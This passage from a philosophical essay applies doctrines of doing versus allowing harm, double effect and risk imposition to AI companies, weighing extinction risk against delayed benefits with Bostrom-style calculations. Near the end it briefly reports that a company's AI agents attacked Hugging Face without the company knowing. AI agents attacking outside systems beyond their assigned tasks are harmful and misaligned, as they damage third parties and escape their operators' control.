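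Judging acts by people's prospects can also require an agent to start an act and then abandon it after learning more. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) summarises a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk in which three people are shut inside identical suitcases, two on a railway track and one on a footbridge above it. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but stop a train from killing the other two. Since nobody knows who is where, pushing lowers each person's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third, so somebody who judges only by prospects should start pushing. But suppose pushing takes an hour, and after half an hour you can see who is inside. Continuing would then mean certain death for a known person, so by the same standard you should stop, having traumatised that person and saved nobody.

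A variation by the philosopher Caspar Hare raises a problem for refusing to push. Each of three buttons would lower one person's risk from two-thirds to one-third without affecting anyone else's. It seems obvious that you should press each button, but pressing all three has the same result as pushing the suitcase. Because Unruh looks separately at each kind of harm, she would probably refuse to push, and would then have to explain what is wrong with pressing the buttons. This doesn't make it harder for her to defend shopping, because shopping doesn't involve killing one person to save two, and shoppers don't find out partway through a trip which people it will kill.

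A bigger problem is that Unruh's limit seems to cover Franz, the SS officer. He doesn't increase his prisoner's risk, because Hans would have killed the prisoner anyway. Unruh accepts that you clearly shouldn't shoot someone whom another gunman would otherwise shoot. She suggests that our intuitions about such cases reflect a suspicion that the victim might have escaped, which nobody can rule out. That may be true of most real cases, but Franz seems just as guilty if we stipulate that the prisoner could not have escaped.

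A deontologist could fix this by combining Unruh's limit with double effect. The constraint would then apply to anyone who intends a harm or increases someone's risk of it. Franz intends the prisoner's death, and the driver in Rescue increases the risk to the person on the path, so the constraint forbids what both do. The shopper does neither. But the constraint may not cover the dealer in Arms Trader, since he may not intend any civilian deaths and civilians are in no more danger because of him. Someone who thinks he must refuse will need another principle.

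### Do the same defences excuse an AI company?

In another of Unruh's cases, you can spill an unknown chemical into a well. You know only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue, not when or what the poison will do. She thinks you have a reason not to spill it, however complicated the chemistry. A company that believes its AI system might kill everybody knows about as much as the person at the well, though the harm is less certain. It doesn't know how the system would kill people, but unlike the shopper, it knows that its action makes harm more likely rather than less.

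The table shows what each defence would excuse if it worked.

| Defence | Shopping trip | Dangerous AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could foresee the harm | Excused | Not excused |
| Other people's choices came between | Mostly excused | Excused for misuse only |
| The causal chain was too long or obscure | Excused | Excused if the chain is long |
| The victims would not otherwise have existed | Excused for very distant harms | Not excused if it kills people alive today |
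| Staying still would also have been a doing | Excused | Not excused |
| Nobody intended the harm | Excused | Excused if the benefits are in proportion |
| Nobody's risk went up | Excused | Excused only if the risk would have been there anyway |
| The act serves the long-term future | Not excused | Excused if it makes the future better |

Bennett's account helps the shopper because the exact future depends on her sitting still as much as on her going out. An extinction that a company's system causes doesn't depend on the company's inaction in this way. The company's staff could do countless things other than build the system, and if they did almost any of them, that system would never exist.

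The defence from long causal chains would excuse both if Mystery Box had not discredited it.

Double effect is more useful to a builder. It removes the special weight on harm that the company does but doesn't intend, and requires only that the harm be proportionate to the benefits. If a net gain in lives is enough, the company can reason much as a consequentialist would and build whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Deontologists who rely on double effect to justify ordinary acts such as shopping then lose their main reason for being stricter about AI than consequentialists are.

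Unruh's defence excuses a company only if it replaces one risk with another, and most AI companies add risk. In the earlier example of three companies, most of the risk would exist anyway, but each company still raises everyone's risk by one percentage point, and the constraint applies fully to that increase. The company also can't defend the increase as small. Unruh does allow people to impose slight risks when a ban would take away control over their own lives, as a ban on gas ovens would. But she doesn't extend this to dropping stones from a balcony for fun, or to grave harms that are very likely, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk is far too serious to count as slight.

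A careful company whose exit would *raise* the total risk to 22 percent has a better case. It is like someone who replaces a loose rock with a steadier one. But this comparison holds only if death from the company's own system and death from a rival's system are the same kind of harm. If they are different kinds, the company is like the ambulance's owners, who make one kind of death more likely and another less likely. Unruh's examples don't show whether the two are the same kind of harm.

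MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution has the oddest results. It forbids an ordinary trip to the supermarket but could permit a company to build superintelligence, if the company is trying to secure the long-term future and its work actually improves that future in expectation. Anthropic says something close to this about itself. A company that builds AI only to cure today's patients would not be excused, because the distant harms would outweigh its near-term benefits, as they outweigh the benefits of the supermarket trip.

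Building an AI system also has ordinary unpredictable effects, such as changing who is born, and a deontologist should judge those effects separately. If Unruh is right, the company may ignore the deaths these effects lead to, just as the shopper may, because nobody is in more danger beforehand. The company must still consider the chance that its system will poison the well.

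## Is failing to prevent a catastrophe as bad as causing one?

Suppose somebody else is about to poison the well, and you could easily stop them but don't. Consequentialists think you had as much reason to stop them as you would have had not to poison it yourself, because in both cases your choice decides whether people die. Bernard Williams called this *negative responsibility*, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. According to Pomona College's course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he thought it made us responsible for too much, especially for things that other people do.

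Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973) describes an explorer called Jim, who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty innocent captives. If Jim shoots one of them, the soldiers' captain will free the other nineteen. If he refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. A utilitarian thinks it obvious that Jim should shoot. Williams suspected that shooting was right, but denied that counting the dead was enough to show it. He argued that if Jim refuses, the soldiers do the killing, and it is misleading to describe it as something Jim does through them.

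Williams's claim that utilitarians can't keep their integrity is known as the *integrity objection*, and philosophers disagree about what it is meant to show. On one reading, utilitarianism alienates people from the projects and values that matter most to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* says this worry runs through much of his work. Marshall (2025), in a master's thesis on the objection, instead emphasises that Jim isn't irrational to have misgivings about killing, even if killing is for the best, because some ethical feelings don't reduce to any system. The complaint about alienation seems weak when the alternative is extinction, since nobody's projects are worth eight billion lives. But Marshall's point still applies, since a safety researcher could be right to join an AI company and also right to be troubled by what it does.

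Jim's choice is also much easier to justify than an AI company's. In Williams's story, the captives beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, and the one he shoots would have died anyway. The people an AI company endangers have not asked it to build anything, and nobody has guaranteed that they will be spared if it does.

### Two drowned children

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) gave the best-known argument that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In his example, Smith will gain if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he walks in, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches the boy drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels thinks Jones behaved no better than Smith. Since the only difference is that Smith killed and Jones let die, he concludes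 that this difference doesn't matter in itself, and that other factors explain why most killings are worse than most failures to save. In a companion article, *Killing and Starving to Death*, he argues that our duty not to let people starve is as strong as our duty not to kill them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Scott Hill argues that the cases differ in another way, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith's cousin was in no danger until Smith attacked him. He adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and holds him under. Hill thinks this man is worse than both Smith and Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Most people's intuitions about the third man are probably less firm than Hill's.

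Frances Kamm's reply is more useful for thinking about AI. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life. If she is right, people who do harm can be made to sacrifice more to undo it than people who allow it, even when both are equally wicked. We could then demand more from a company whose system is killing people than from a rival that only watches.

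Kagan points out that one pair of cases can't show that a factor never matters. Salt improves soup and ruins coffee, so you learn little about salted soup by tasting salted coffee. Quinn's distinction between justification and blame also explains why Smith and Jones seem equally bad. He holds only that killing is harder to justify than letting die, and neither man has any justification. Rachels's cases do show that allowing harm can be as blameworthy as doing it. A company that found a lethal flaw in a rival's system, and kept quiet because the disaster would help its business, would be no better than Jones.

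### Why doing harm might be harder to justify

Woollard's argument that our bodies belong to us develops an earlier argument by Quinn. Quinn argues that if we may run over the man on the path in Rescue whenever other people would gain more than he would lose, he has no real say in what happens to him. We would have to spare him if he would lose more than they would gain, but his refusal would not be a reason to spare him.

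Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's argument supports some constraints but doesn't show that they should be constraints against *doing* harm. The argument is also compatible with giving people strong rights over the upper halves of their bodies and weak rights over the lower halves. Woollard tries to fill this gap by distinguishing two ways of intruding on someone. My behaviour intrudes on what is yours if I injure you, and your needs intrude on what is mine if morality requires me to use my body or belongings to save you. She argues that a body can't really belong to someone without protection from both, so we need a rule against doing harm and a permission to allow it. Neither the rule nor the permission is absolute. For example, she thinks I might have to drive someone having a heart attack to hospital, even if this badly damaged my car.

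Ownership also affects whether an agent does harm or merely allows it. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and a parked car is in its way. Bob drives the car off to get to hospital, and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard thinks Bob merely allows the death if the car is Bob's, but kills Victor if the car is Victor's.

Her defence forbids companies to do harm as strictly as it forbids individuals, because that rule protects victims. But it gives companies less permission to allow harm, because that permission protects the agent, and a company has no body to protect. Making a company spend money on preventing a catastrophe intrudes on its shareholders' property, which is much less serious than taking over someone's body. A deontologist can therefore demand far more prevention from an AI company than from an individual, although this still wouldn't entitle the company to do harm in order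 to prevent harm.

Consequentialists can explain the appeal of the doctrine without accepting it. Bennett thought that killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. Most things you could do this afternoon would not kill anyone, but very few would save a drowning stranger. He saw no moral difference between the two when they are equally easy to avoid. On his view, we should usually judge a company more harshly for its own disaster than for a rival's, because it could easily have chosen not to build its own system but might have struggled to stop the rival. If it could have stopped the rival just as easily, with one phone call for example, we should judge it equally harshly for both.

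### Can an omission be a cause?

A simpler defence of the doctrine would be that people who allow harm don't cause it. The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks absences can't cause anything. If a gardener goes on holiday and the plants die, then on his view neither the lack of water nor the gardener's failure to come home is a further event that kills them. Most modern theories of causation imply the opposite. The plants would have lived if the gardener had watered them, so the failure to water them passes the but-for test.

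In *Four Friendly Critics* (2012), Moore replies to several objections, including one from Jonathan Schaffer. Schaffer argues that many obvious killings work by removing something that was preventing death. For example, pulling the trigger of many guns releases a part that was holding back the firing mechanism. If absences can't be causes, it seems that someone who shoots or beheads a person has not caused the death. Moore answers that a beheading does cause death, but accepts that some other ways of removing protection cause nothing.

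Moore applies this to an Alabama case from 1894. Judge Tally stopped a telegram that would have warned a man named Ross that the Skeltons were coming to kill him, and they shot Ross. Moore thinks Tally was less responsible than the gunmen. He adds that if Tally had sent the warning himself and then cancelled it, he would have been no more responsible than anyone else who could have saved Ross and didn't. An AI executive who blocked a warning from the company's safety team would be more like the real Tally, because the warning was somebody else's.

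When either of two people's omissions would have been enough for a harm to occur, courts mostly hold neither person liable, and Moore thinks neither is morally responsible. Carolina Sartorio disagrees. Suppose a safety measure would work only if two AI companies both adopted it, and both ignored the proposal. On Moore's view, neither would be responsible for the disaster the measure would have prevented, though each could still be responsible for harm its own system did. That seems far too lenient, since together they could have prevented the disaster and neither tried.

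Even if Moore is right about causation, people can be to blame for what they let happen. Bennett thought it was a muddle to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as similar to "I had nothing to do with it".

### Omissions on both sides

Both sides of the AI debate accuse each other of letting people die. A company that keeps building AI says that staying out would let a worse builder win. Critics answer that the company could campaign for a halt, and that by not doing so it is failing to prevent a catastrophe. Supporters of faster development say that any halt would let people die of diseases that AI might cure.

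One such supporter, replying to a complaint that nobody gave AI companies the right to risk everybody's lives, rejects any asymmetry between acts and omissions. The supporter gives substantial weight both to people alive today and to the long-term future. To them, the case that faster progress benefits people alive today seems fairly strong, while the long-term case for delay seems weak and very uncertain. They therefore consider accelerating AI morally acceptable, as long as it comes with adequate safety measures.

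Rejecting the asymmetry makes the deaths of patients count fully against a delay, but it also makes every other failure to help count fully. If a company is as responsible for patients who die during a pause as it would be for killing them, it is equally responsible for patients who die because it used its computers to write advertisements instead of studying cancer. A company that appeals to negative responsibility to support building must also accept responsibility for those deaths, and for any catastrophe it could have prevented by spending more on safety.

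Those who think causing deaths is worse than allowing them have to decide whether delaying advanced AI only allows deaths, and this may depend on who imposes the delay. Jeff McMahan describes a man who jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. An enemy pulls the net away, and so kills him. In another of McMahan's cases, your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to give a tenth of your income to a poor village, where people will die without it. If you call to stop him, you only let them die, because the money is yours and has not yet reached them.

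A company that stops its own research is like someone ringing their accountant. A government that bans the research is stopping somebody else's rescue. The philosopher Matthew Hanser thinks this is harder to justify than ordinary allowing if the resources that victims need don't belong to the person interfering. But the driver in Rescue was also on her way to save people, and a police officer would do nothing wrong by stopping her from running over the man on the path. If building AI now would endanger other people in a similar way, a government may stop it for the same reason.

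### The cost of a year's delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much is lost by delaying space settlement if future people count morally. The local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second's delay in settling it would mean that more than ten trillion people never exist.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about building quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny part of what humanity could achieve, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

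Bostrom also noticed that the argument changes for someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. That person has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before the benefits arrive. He analyzes the question from this narrower view in his 2026 paper on superintelligence, and says he left the wider view for future work that "might never get done".

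A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and that waiting a year to build it would cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. If a trillion more people will live over the next million years provided humanity survives, a year's delay would mean about a million fewer of those future lives, because that future would start a year later.

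| Who counts | Lives lost by waiting | Expected lives saved by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 62 million | 40 million | Launch |
| People alive now and future people | 63 million | 5.04 billion | Wait |

If only people alive now count, the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.78 percentage points to be worthwhile. If future people count too, about 0.006 points is enough.

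The case for launching is weaker if superintelligence would add only ten years to each life. Waiting would then deprive the 62 million patients of 620 million years in total. Extinction would take away the 40 years that an average person has left and the ten that AI would have added. Cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would therefore save an expected 2 billion years, which makes waiting better even if future people don't count.

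A deontologist may also want to wait for the sake of people alive now. In the first row of the table, launching kills 40 million people in expectation, and waiting allows 62 million to die. If a death the builder causes counts more than 1.55 times as much as one it allows, the builder should wait. Many people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. But in a version Kamm discusses, there are five people on each track. A consequentialist doesn't mind which group dies, while to most other people it seems clearly wrong to divert the trolley. Similarly, a launch expected to kill exactly as many people as it saved would need some further justification.

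How people feel about a delay may depend on how it is described. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one plan would certainly save 200, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same plan was described as one under which 400 would die, only 22 percent chose it. Some critics think the doctrine of doing and allowing rests on a similar confusion between causing a loss and failing to provide a gain. Kamm answers that it would still be wrong to run over one healthy person to get five others to hospital for an antivenom, although all six stand to lose their lives. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust our first reactions to phrases such as "deaths caused by delay" and "cures that arrive late".

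A supporter of acceleration might object that nobody knows whether a delay would lower the risk at all. This is a fair objection to the half-point reduction in the example, but it applies to the short-term case as well as the long-term one, because extinction would also kill everyone alive today.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's 2026 paper also considers how long to wait if safety improves over time. In its basic model with safety progress, which counts only people now alive, the best time to launch is when the risk of extinction has fallen to

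(*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *r*),

where *m* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *n* is the rate with it, and *r* measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40 and *n* at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the builder should launch once the risk is below about 19 percent. If it halves every year, the builder should wait until it is about 3 percent, because waiting achieves more. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the wait is about eight months with slow progress and two and a half years with fast progress.

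The model exaggerates the harm of short delays. An annual death rate of 1 in 40 gives people the right average lifespan, but only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, because most people are not old. Using that figure in the formula lowers the first threshold from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

Bostrom summarises a more complicated version of the model as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. So he suggests moving quickly until then, and being ready to pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to pause, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are only a few months apart, so competition may prevent a company that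 has moved quickly from pausing, and it will then have taken on the danger of moving quickly without gaining the time for safety work.

### Letting oneself do harm

A company that has already released a dangerous model is more than a bystander if the model later threatens people, but its position is not quite that of someone deciding whether to release one. Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have studied cases like this, in which people can still stop a threat they set in motion. In Poisoner, a woman poisoned a teapot this morning, and a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she keeps quiet, she *lets herself do harm*.

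Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* compares two versions of the case. In one, the poisoner has time either to warn the man or to rescue two strangers who are drowning in a pond. Most people think she must warn him, even though she would save more lives at the pond. In the other, two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by running over somebody trapped on the road. Most people think she must not run that person over. So letting yourself do harm seems worse than letting other harm happen, but not as bad as doing harm now.

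Persson doubts that anyone can justify this. He finds something repulsively self-indulgent in caring more about the people you have endangered than about others in equal danger, as if the point were to keep yourself free of blame. Unruh answers that the poisoner wronged the man by exposing him to a risk, and therefore has a special obligation to protect him. This obligation is stronger than her duty to help strangers but weaker than her duty not to harm anyone.

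She thinks the obligation holds even if the poisoner was not at fault, for example because someone else had put arsenic in a jar labelled as sugar. The poisoner should still hurry back as soon as she finds out. A company therefore can't refuse to fix a dangerous model on the grounds that nobody could have foreseen the danger. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, but once it found out, it had a stronger duty than any other company to stop them, however the California lawsuit turns out.

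The obligation can also outlast the people who made the original decision. Unruh's example is a city council that bought cheap, faulty switches for its railway. If the council fails to replace them, it lets itself do harm, even if all its members have changed. A campaign group that had no part in the purchase, and could have pressed for new switches but didn't, merely allows the harm. By the same reasoning, an AI company stays responsible for an old model after the engineers who built it have left.

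Consequentialists don't believe in special obligations of this kind, but they usually reach the same conclusion about a released model, because the company that made it understands it best and may be the only one that can switch it off. The two views disagree when the company could do more good elsewhere. Suppose its safety team can protect either 100 people from its own model or 150 people from a rival's. A consequentialist would protect the 150. Someone who counts the company's own potential victims twice would protect the 100, but would switch to the rival's potential victims if there were more than 200 of them.

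Publishing a model's weights may make it impossible for a company to meet this obligation later. Unruh discusses a similar case in which an agent can disable a button that she might later want to press to undo a mistake. Unruh thinks that if we should reverse our wrong actions when we can, we should not take away our own power to reverse them. A company with serious doubts about a model therefore has a reason to keep the weights on its own computers, so that it can still withdraw the model.

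It is harder to say what duties a company has after helping to start an AI race, because its rivals chose to join and some might have done so anyway. But if the company's work made dangerous systems arrive sooner, it has put people at risk and has a stronger duty than a bystander to protect them. The strength of that duty depends on how much difference the company's work made, which nobody can measure well.

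The company might argue that it has to keep building because it helped create the danger and must now defend people against it. Hanna's Two Buttons case suggests why this doesn't follow. An agent has started something that is about to kill five people, and she can save them only by pressing a button that would kill somebody else. Pressing it still seems wrong, even though she put the five in danger. Similarly, having helped start the race doesn't entitle a company to impose a new danger to win it. If its own system would lower the risk to everyone, it can defend building on that ground, but so could a company that had nothing to do with starting the race. Its history instead gives it a stronger reason to use its money and influence to get everybody to stop.
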